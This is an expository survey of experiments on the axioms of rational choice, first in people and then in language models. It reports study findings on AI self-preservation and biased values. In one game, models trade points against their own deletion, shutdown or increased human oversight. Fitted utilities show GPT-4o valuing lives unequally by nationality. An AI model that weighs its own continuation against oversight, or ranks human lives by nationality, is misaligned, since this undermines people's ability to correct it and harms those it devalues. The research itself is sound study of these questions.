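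People who wanted to follow a rule were no more likely to follow it. Those who accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who rejected it, a difference that could be due to chance. Milton Friedman and Savage argued in 1952 that people would not deliberately break axioms that appeal to them. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that people will choose as the axioms require.

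For independence, the evidence of mistakes is much weaker. In 63% of conflicts, people kept their lottery choices, either dropping the rule or leaving the conflict alone. In an online version with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, but those who had accepted the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that rule just as often. Nobody has a good reason to follow the opposite rule, so some of these changes probably reflect confusion or a willingness to go along with whatever rule is on the screen.

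People can keep a choice without defending it, though. They kept their choices in 70% of the conflicts over dominance, a rule that forbids only choosing a plainly worse lottery. Tiredness may partly explain this. In a version where turning down a rule cost $1, people left 33% of their first conflicts unchanged and 65% of their last.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried a more direct method in 1974. They gave 29 people an Allais problem with imaginary money, showed each of them an argument against their choice, and asked them to choose again. Violating the sure-thing principle was still the most common pattern. A later experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Those who had broken the principle read Savage's case for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case against it.

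| | Followed it afterwards | Broke it afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it at first | 54 | 33 | 87 |
| Broke it at first | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 61 | 147 |

Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did, but the number of violations hardly changed. At first, the violations were split about equally between two opposite patterns. Afterwards, 50 people chose the pattern Allais defended and only 11 chose the reverse, for which nobody has offered an argument. Most of the people who began with the reverse pattern gave it up, as we would expect if it was a mistake.

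The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who accepted only independence and happened to follow it never had to choose again. If people choose partly at random, asking only the violators to reconsider will reduce violations even if nobody has learned anything. In the Osnabrück experiment, both violators and followers were asked to reconsider, which makes it the better test of independence, although it used only one pair of problems.

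### Higher stakes and greater ability

Economists often suspect that people would reason better if more money depended on it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, which was more than a typical participant's monthly income. Each student had first worked on a different task without a bonus.

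The tasks had right answers. One task was to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive screening result has breast cancer. In the task, 1% of women screened at the age of 40 have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of women with it and 9.6% of women without it. Of 1,000 women, about 8 have cancer and test positive, while about 95 test positive without having it, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or about 8%. Most people guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. Other tasks tested anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate) and the ability to check an if–then rule. Another task, the cognitive reflection test, consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.

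Raising the bonus from $1.30 to $130 made students spend about 40% longer on the questions, but they hardly did any better. Only scores on the cognitive reflection test improved by a statistically significant amount. Even with the larger bonus, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task. A group of 68 researchers and students of experimental economics had predicted that performance would improve by about 25%.

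These tasks show that people can care a great deal about getting something right and still get it wrong. An Allais choice that people still make when the stakes are high could therefore be a mistake. Grether and Plott's preference reversals, which became more common with real money, may be mistakes of this kind. The tasks did not involve preferences between lotteries, so they don't show whether high stakes would reduce violations of the axioms.

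Studies of cognitive ability give mixed results too. In 2008 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported that many biases, including anchoring and framing, were largely unrelated to students' scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each student in their framing experiments saw only one version of a problem. In earlier work they had given students both versions of the disease problem, and those with higher scores were somewhat less likely to contradict themselves. Ability seems to help people who can see that two answers should agree, but it doesn't seem to make them look for the conflict.

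Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment tests the independence axiom more directly. People with below-average scores on a cognitive reflection test changed their choices to fit the axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If violations of independence were errors that careful thought exposes, the more reflective group should have changed their choices more often. They did so less often, and were about as likely to drop the axiom as to change their choices.

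### Lotteries without the risk

Even willing and able people may misjudge a lottery because its value is hard to work out. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by comparing lotteries with riskless versions that require the same arithmetic. He described each lottery as 100 boxes, for example 90 that hold $25 and 10 that hold nothing. In the lottery version, the participant receives the contents of one box picked at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant receives the average of all 100 boxes, here $22.50, for certain. Attitudes to risk can't affect the value of a mirror, so anyone who values this one at $18 has made a mistake.

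People valued lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse for losses. In the main sample of 184 people, this fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors, which pay a lottery's average payoff for certain, as for the lotteries themselves. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong. For example, the mirror of an even chance of winning $14 or losing $10 pays $2 for certain, yet people demanded too large a prize before accepting mirrors of this kind. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from the average payoff with lotteries (correlation 0.68). Only 14% of people showed the patterns for lotteries but not for mirrors.

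Critics replied that many participants had not understood the task. In *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, Wu (2025) announced a reanalysis with three colleagues. Before the experiment, participants had answered multiple-choice questions about how lotteries and mirrors pay, and 75% made at least one error. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was correct, but the median valuation of a lottery still followed prospect theory. About 21% of all participants valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports that in a similar test for mirrors, 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25.

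Confusion matters here because random answers resemble the pattern prospect theory describes. Someone who picks a value between $0 and $25 at random will name $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a 10% chance of $25 (worth $2.50 on average) and far too little for a 90% chance. A person who answers at random will make these errors for lotteries and mirrors alike, which could also explain the correlation between them.

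In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the mean valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task, and about three-quarters of all departures were in that direction. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also remained strong in this group. He added that the questions were meant to teach. People had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and the error rate for mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last.

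Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] “Complexity” 2*, defended using the median because only 3% of people valued the mirror of a 10% chance close to the mean. He thought the share of people who behave as a theory predicts was a better measure than the median or the mean. On that measure, lotteries and mirrors differed clearly among people who had made no errors. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, accepted that the median is often a good statistic but argued that here it hides how lopsided the errors are. Experiments that use simple choices instead of valuations have given conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose almost identically with lotteries and mirrors, while Wu found large differences in his own.

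The reanalysis makes it unlikely that difficulty with arithmetic alone explains how people value lotteries, since the typical person who understood the instructions valued the mirrors correctly. But some of those people still made errors with mirrors that leaned in one direction, and random answers are a less convincing explanation for those errors. Oprea points out that risk can itself make a problem harder to think about. The gap between lotteries and mirrors may therefore reflect both further mistakes and real attitudes to risk, which his design cannot separate.

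Even if Oprea is clearly right, his findings help the model's defenders only indirectly. His gain lotteries all offer the same $25 prize. If a person names a higher price whenever the chance of winning is higher, some utility function fits all her prices, however far they are from the average payoffs. The fourfold pattern for these lotteries therefore breaks none of the four axioms. It is relevant to independence because prospect theory uses the same distorted weights to explain the Allais choices. If the weights come from poor arithmetic, the Allais choices may too, but nobody has shown this by using Oprea's method to remove the risk from an Allais problem.

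### Limited minds and simple rules

Herbert Simon objected in 1955 that the rational-agent model requires information and computation that no person has. He proposed bounded rationality instead, in which people settle for what is good enough. Suppose a woman looking for a flat takes the first one she sees with two bedrooms for less than $1,500 a month. If flats A and B both qualify, she takes whichever she sees first, so no ranking of the flats predicts her choice. She may regret missing the better flat, but searching for longer would have taken more time and effort.

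The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this idea into a method in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They ask which mental strategy h, among those that a person's brain can carry out, gives the highest value of

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of the time and effort that h takes]

When thinking takes effort, a biased answer can be optimal. Suppose someone estimates a price by starting from a number she has just heard, which is $80 too high. Each round of thought halves her error. Reducing the error by $1 is worth $1 to her, and avoiding a round of effort is worth $6. The first three rounds reduce the error by $40, $20 and $10. A fourth would reduce it by only $5, so she should stop with an estimate that is still $10 too high.

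The results from Nairobi don't fit this simple version well. If accuracy mattered 100 times as much, she should continue for ten rounds and end up less than 10 cents from the right price, but a hundredfold increase in the bonus hardly reduced anchoring. Lieder and Griffiths could reply that people are motivated enough but lack better strategies, and Enke and colleagues favour a similar explanation for their harder tasks. But a theory that can adjust both the assumed effort of thinking and the list of available strategies can fit almost any behaviour, unless researchers measure these independently. The approach also keeps expected utility as its standard, but applies it to ways of thinking instead of single choices. On this view, an inconsistent choice can come from a strategy that a perfectly rational designer would have picked for a limited brain.

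Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist, makes a stronger claim for simple rules. With Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig he proposed the priority heuristic in 2006, a rule for choosing between gambles that offer gains:

1. Compare the smallest possible gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the better minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
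3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

A person who follows this rule stops at step 1 when choosing between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and takes the 3,000. She takes the chance of 4,000 when the choice is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, because both minimums are zero and the chances of getting nothing differ by only 5 points. This pattern is the common-ratio effect. The rule also produces the cycle in Tversky's five gambles, because the chances differ by about 4 points between neighbouring gambles and about 17 between the first and last. The rule predicted many other choices poorly in later experiments, but it shows how one simple procedure can break both independence and transitivity.

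Gigerenzer argues that we should judge such rules by how well they work in a given environment, not by whether they are consistent. A complicated method has to estimate more quantities from limited data, and the errors in those estimates can outweigh its advantages. When the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 investment models in 2009, none consistently did better on new data than dividing the money equally between the available assets. This is a good argument for simplicity, but an investor who always divides her money equally need not be incoherent. To defend incoherence, Gigerenzer needs cases where a rule that breaks the axioms does better than an equally simple rule that satisfies them. The Dutch households in which a more consistent chooser managed the finances were also wealthier, which suggests that inconsistency can cost people money, though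 that evidence is only a correlation.

### Caring about more than the model allows

Simon, Lieder and Gigerenzer attribute the departures to people's limits. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Lara Buchak argue that someone without those limits could still depart from the model.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen objected that economists use a single preference ordering to stand for what a person chooses, what she wants and what is good for her. These can differ, and Sen thought that someone with one all-purpose ordering who never distinguished them would be a fool. He calls it sympathy if knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, so that helping the victim improves your own welfare. He calls it commitment if you feel no worse but think that torture is wrong and act to stop it. A person who acts from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for her.

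Much of this is compatible with the four axioms, which allow an agent to value anything. Sen later attacked consistency more directly. A polite guest may take an apple from a bowl that holds two, but take nothing when only one is left. Her choice between an apple and nothing depends on what else is in the bowl, which breaks the rule that removing an option she didn't choose shouldn't change her choice. We can restore consistency by treating "taking the last apple" as a different outcome from "taking an apple". That is reasonable, but it requires knowing about manners, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether the guest has made a mistake. Lotteries involve no manners, which may be one reason Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected so many violations of this rule.

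Buchak defends the Allais choices themselves. She argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a person has to decide how much weight to give to the worst outcomes compared with the best, and that neither her utilities nor her beliefs settle this. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For a lottery with outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, its value is

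u(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of x₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to improvements that she may not get. The table applies both rules to Allais's best-known problem, with utility equal to the square root of the prize in millions of dollars.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
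|---|---|---|
| First choice: $1 million for certain | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| First choice: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing | 1.114 | 0.992 |
| Second choice: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Second choice: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.224 | 0.022 |

An expected utility maximiser with this utility function gambles in both choices. Buchak's agent takes the certain million in the first and gambles in the second, as many people do. The formula resembles prospect theory's, but Buchak interprets it differently. Her agent believes the stated probabilities and calculates correctly, but cares how good and bad outcomes are spread across the possibilities, and thinks an average is the wrong way to judge a gamble she will take only once.

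The main objection to Buchak's theory is that an agent who follows it may plan one thing and later prefer another, which exposes her to the money pumps used against agents who violate independence. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that the theory may no longer produce the Allais choices once we include the other risks in a person's life. A prize of $1 million is not a final outcome, since its value depends on how the rest of the person's life goes. Buchak responds to criticisms about the Allais preferences and Dutch books in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). Her position does not depend on how many people retract their Allais choices, because a careful reasoner could make those choices while knowing that they violate the axiom.

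### Which axioms survive as standards

Transitivity is the best candidate for a standard that people accept but fail to meet. Most people endorse it, they usually correct their choices when they see a conflict, and it has the strongest money-pump argument. Dominance is also a secure standard. People often miss violations and often leave them uncorrected, but hardly anyone argues that choosing a plainly worse lottery is reasonable. The same is true of framing effects when the two descriptions mean the same thing.

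The independence axiom remains disputed. Savage's defence of it persuades about half of those who break it, Allais's argument against it persuades more than a third of those who follow it, and more reflective people are no more inclined to follow it. Some violations in Allais's problem are surely slips or bad arithmetic, but the experiments don't justify treating all of them as mistakes. The requirement that people assign a single probability to each event is similarly disputed, since Ellsberg found that some people who violated it stood by their choices after thinking them over.

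Experiments have barely tested completeness or continuity. Nielsen and Rehbeck made participants pick one lottery from every set, so a participant with no preference looked the same as one with a preference. The prizes and losses were also too small to tempt anyone to violate continuity by refusing even the slightest risk. The case for completeness therefore still rests on the disputed money-pump argument against preferential gaps.

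## Choice tests on language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, then train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders score highly. They don't write a utility function into it. The resulting system could have one set of preferences, or its answers to different questions could be largely unrelated. To find out which, researchers have given language models the same kinds of tests as people. The choices are hypothetical, so the tests measure a model's stated choices, not whether it acts on the same preferences.

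### Budgets in 2023

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave budgets like those in the Dutch study to GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each series of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at varying prices. Each pair was two risky assets, money today and in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. GPT-3.5 completed 100 series for each pair, and its average scores on the efficiency index were between 0.997 and 0.999. Americans who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

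As with the Dutch budgets, a simple habit such as always spending 50 points on each good would earn a perfect score. GPT-3.5 went beyond such a habit by shifting points towards the cheaper good. But its average consistency scores fell to between 0.698 and 0.901 when the instructions gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and to between 0.780 and 0.908 when it had to pick one of eleven listed divisions. People's scores also fell, but by less.

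Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on common phrases such as "equal split" and "all or nothing" when the format was unfamiliar. Andrews adds that a test with two goods and few budgets is limited, and that language models can easily answer far more demanding tests.

### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

Most later researchers have used pairwise choices. They show a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and tell it to reply with one letter. They then look for a utility scale that would explain thousands of these answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models with 500 outcomes, which included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which to ask about,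 favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had so far appeared in few comparisons.

The fitted scale gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x is 0.6 higher on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time. The formula behaves much like the logit choice rule, but it allows some outcomes to be noisier than others.

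A scale with this many adjustable numbers can fit some answers by chance, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested it on choices they had left out of the fit. Its predictions were more accurate for larger models, whose answers also formed cycles less often. In the largest models, three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that answers at random.

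These results concern completeness and transitivity, which is all that Mazeika and colleagues mean by "coherent". They tested expected utility separately, with lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated the utility of each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The gap was smaller in larger models, including when the model had to work out the odds itself, as when it compared a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates. A small average gap can still hide large errors in special cases such as Allais's problems.

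They also found that a simple statistical model could predict the fitted utilities from a language model's internal activity, and that it did so more successfully for larger models. This is some evidence that language models actually use utilities, rather than just choosing as if they did, though a network can contain information that doesn't affect its choices. On open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

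Mazeika and colleagues also used the scale to compare the utility of lives in different countries. They fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country, and calculated from these curves that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. On such a curve, every tenfold increase in lives adds the same amount of utility, so a modest difference in utility between two countries corresponds to a large exchange rate between their lives.

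### Which option comes first

A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, and the software then usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the standard formula for this is the logit choice rule, with the scores as utilities:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

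The sum runs over all possible next words, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. So within a single prompt, every model that works this way chooses as if it had utilities. Whether an option keeps the same utility from one prompt to the next is an open question.

Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve models that answered without reasoning first. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their choices were nearly always transitive. But they often treated two identical portfolios very differently depending on their labels. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The table gives scores for five of the models,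 where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Transitivity | Treats identical options alike | Ignores a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

GPT-4o's score of 0.009 means that, when two portfolios were identical, it gave one label more than 99% of the probability on average. A score of 0.3 in the last column means the odds changed by a factor of nearly six, for example from 2:1 to more than 11:1. Llama's high scores partly reflect weak preferences. The same difference in return or risk changed its odds far less than Gemma's, and a model that is close to 50–50 on everything can show little inconsistency on these measures.

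Before scoring transitivity, Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by presenting each pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two results. Suppose a portfolio is worth 1 more than its rival and the label A adds 3 to whichever option carries it. The gap in favour of A is 1 + 3 = 4 when the better portfolio is A and −1 + 3 = 2 when it is B. Half the difference is 1, the true gap in utility. The model would still usually answer A in both orders, so it would usually pick the worse portfolio when that one came first. The correction recovers a stable ranking, but someone who asks the question once gets the uncorrected answer. Buchanan and Foster found that position affected the choice mainly when the options were nearly equal, which limits how much utility a wrong choice loses.

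Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders. They argue that always answering A is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and they found that treating such answers as 50–50 made the scale much better at predicting other choices. This shows that averaging is useful, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. To tell the two apart, one would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model still answers A every time. They measure completeness by how decisively a model answers, which has the same problem, because a model forced to choose can answer decisively without having compared the options.

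### When averaging creates a ranking

Averaging can also create a ranking where there was none. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Between them, the acts violated seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and not causing physical harm. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, for a total of 60 sets. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model and compared the results with three standards.

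- In 60% of the sets, the more likely answer to every question fitted a single ranking of the principles.
- In 13%, every answer also had a probability of at least 90%.
- In 22%, the probabilities could have come from a model that picks one of several rankings at random each time.

The models did far better than chance on the first standard. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and random answers to all of them would fit a single ranking only about once in 400 sets. A set of answers can meet the first standard but fail the last. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 60% of the time, its more likely answers fit the ranking A, B, C. But no mixture of rankings could produce these percentages, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2 and the limit for any mixture is 1.

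Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or whether the answers produced one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of these four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's individual sets.

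| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Likelier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A over B, B over C, A over C |

Both orders of presentation produce a cycle, but their average is a perfectly consistent ranking.

Whether such instability is a fault depends on what counts as the same outcome. A model may reasonably rank a grave betrayal above a minor injury and a serious injury above a minor betrayal, so rankings that vary with severity need not be inconsistent. Averaging over severity levels treats every act of disloyalty as the same outcome. But if the ranking changes when the same acts are listed in reverse order, the model is inconsistent. We could restore consistency by counting "the act listed first" as part of the outcome,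 but this would fit almost any behaviour, as the utility function for the twitching robot does.

### Small differences between outcomes

The 500 outcomes on Mazeika's list differ so much that even a model with only a rough idea of what is good would rarely have circular preferences among, for example, a kayak, a fall in poverty and an asteroid. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used outcomes that differ less. They took outcomes from the same list and changed one feature of each to write a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a deep slump to a mild one. They kept 100 ladders whose order another language model, GPT-5.5, had confirmed.

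The study then had models choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers a mild recession to a deep one should choose the mild one over any other outcome at least as often as it chooses the deep one. But when these choice rates were plotted across the seven versions on a ladder, on average only 59.5% of the curves never dipped as the versions improved, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. The models could tell which versions were better, since they chose the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly. A large enough dip creates a cycle, in which a model prefers version 5 to version 4, version 4 to some other outcome, and that outcome to version 5.

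This result conflicts with Mazeika's less than it seems to. A curve has six steps, and if each had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 40% of curves would fail. Many dips are also too small to change which option the model usually chooses, so they produce no cycle. Most curves rose overall, with a statistically reliable upward trend in 77%. The models' choices seem to reflect large differences in value fairly reliably, but not small ones.

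The test can also be too lenient. A flat curve never dips, so a model that always answers A would get a perfect score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with reasoning switched on, but its curves were notably flat and only 58% of them had a reliable upward trend. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to which model is most consistent.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, reached an even more negative conclusion using a narrower choice. Their models played a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In most versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty for the model, such as deletion, shutdown or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers looked for models that gave up points once the stakes were high enough. They tested eight models on six consequences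 and judged that only 5 of the 48 combinations showed meaningful coherence, while 26 showed no trade-off.

The absence of a trade-off does not violate any axiom, though. The prompt set maximising points as the goal, and a model that always takes 3 is consistent. It may give more weight to points than to the threatened deletion, or treat the threat as unlikely to be carried out. The better evidence of inconsistency is that Mikaelson and colleagues classed 46% of combinations as having unstable transitions between choices as the severity changed.

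### One ranking or several

A model's answers might vary because of noise around one set of preferences, or because it switches between several. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested these explanations on seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 jokes, 50 people whom a runaway car might kill, 50 American cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. With noise around a single ranking, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as strongly as either. The choices broke this rule too often for noise of the usual kind to explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

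Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model of choice in which each answer comes from one of several noisy rankings. It often predicted held-out choices better than a single utility scale. The number of rankings varied widely, even within one language model: Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one for the car dilemmas and about three for the jokes. A mixture of rankings could explain cycles in the same way as majority voting on the company board. Most sets in Wasson and colleagues' data failed an exact test for such a mixture, but a mixture can improve predictions without fitting perfectly.

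The questions about cities and isotopes have right answers, yet it took nearly five rankings to describe the answers that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave about city populations. Some of the variation therefore probably comes from patchy knowledge rather than from several sets of values within the model. The same may be true of choices about politics or poverty, where a model has to estimate consequences as well as evaluate them.

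### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on each of the four axioms and found that the models complied more often when they reasoned first. Reasoning also moved their choices towards the option with the higher expected value. Offered $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, a model that reasons will typically calculate that the gamble has an expected value of $10 and take it. A closer study of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, found that its choices switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at the point where their expected values were equal.

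An agent that maximises expected money satisfies all four axioms, but so does one that consistently avoids risk. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models, which answered without reasoning, were averse to risk. They described each model's choices by

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures the dislike of risk. The estimates of β ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. Consider a portfolio that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15 and another that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30. The riskier one is better for any β below about 0.0054, so GPT-4o mini, at 0.004, should choose it, and GPT-4o, at 0.007, should not. Writing out a calculation probably helps consistency because it applies one formula to every option. That gives no reason to think the formula matches what the user wants.

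Ajayi and colleagues also found that reasoning usually helped. It raised the share of curves without a dip from 25% to 58% for the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 54% to 74% for the middle one and from 41% to 59% for the largest, but lowered it from 80% to 71% for another model, GLM-4.5. The middle version of GPT-5.4 did better than the largest with or without reasoning, which suggests that consistency doesn't simply grow with size. In all three versions, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a reliable upward trend, so flatter curves may explain part of the improvement.

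A model can be consistent in one context and have different preferences in another. When Tak and colleagues told models to act as if they felt a certain emotion, their compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, but a model told to be afraid refused nearly every gamble. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one role at a time, because there is no clear reason why a model playing a weather forecaster should agree with the same model playing an investor. This is sensible for a test, but a utility function measured in one role may be a poor guide to the model's choices in another.

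### How the errors compare with people's

The best-known human departures from the rational-agent model are weak or absent in Qwen3-4B, the reasoning model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely. It showed little loss aversion and weighted probabilities close to their stated values, while people in the classic experiments overweighted small chances. People also tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, but the models showed the reverse pattern. These findings may not hold for larger models, and the original experiments are so famous that the models' training data probably included descriptions of them.

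Language models also show other human patterns, some more strongly than people do. Tak and colleagues report that models almost always avoided unknown odds, whereas about half of the Americans surveyed by Dimmock and colleagues did. Choosing a known 50% chance over an unknown one is not enough to produce Ellsberg's contradiction, since the model might assign the unknown chance a probability below 50%.

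GPT-4o also discounts delayed money much as people do. Mazeika and colleagues offered it $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later, and its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 next month, but $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. More capable models fitted this human pattern better, so they did not move closer to the economist's ideal in every respect.

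People and language models differ most clearly in what triggers their errors. People depart from expected utility mainly when a problem involves losses, certainty or small probabilities. Language models can handle those problems well and still change their answer because of an option's label, its position or the way a price is written. Wording affects people too, but on the budget tests, the only direct comparison here, rewording lowered GPT-3.5's scores more than people's. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showing that others can exploit models' inconsistent probabilities and preferences with Dutch books and money pumps. A trader who controls the wording and order of the offers would have another way to exploit them.

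## Whether measured preferences predict what AI models do

The choices in these tests are hypothetical, so the fitted utilities may describe only how a language model answers a questionnaire. A model that ranks the lives of some nationalities above others is much more dangerous if the ranking affects its work. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether such rankings affect models' work.

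### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They estimated the utilities of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, from pairwise choices. The outcomes were either political policies or numbers of lives saved, where the lives differed by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities predicted choices not used to fit them with 94.4% accuracy on average, and with at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

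The models then entered imaginary writing competitions. They wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Each model did every assignment twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces without seeing the outcomes, and the majority vote decided which was better.

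Across 8,400 such pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, not counting ties. The 95% interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the difference from 50% could easily be chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways, to check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice.

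| Version tested | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model prefers | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to try as hard as possible | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The instruction to try harder reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words.

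Expected utility theory predicts more effort for a better prize only if effort itself lowers the agent's utility. Otherwise, the agent should do its best whenever it prefers winning to losing, however small the prize. Suppose that trying hard raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points but uses up 0.5 units of utility. For a prize worth 10 units, trying hard brings in an expected 1 unit, so it is worthwhile. For a prize worth 1, it brings in 0.1, so it isn't. The results fit neither case. The models' writing did not improve with the size of the prize, but it did improve with one paragraph of encouragement, so they had not already been doing their best. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

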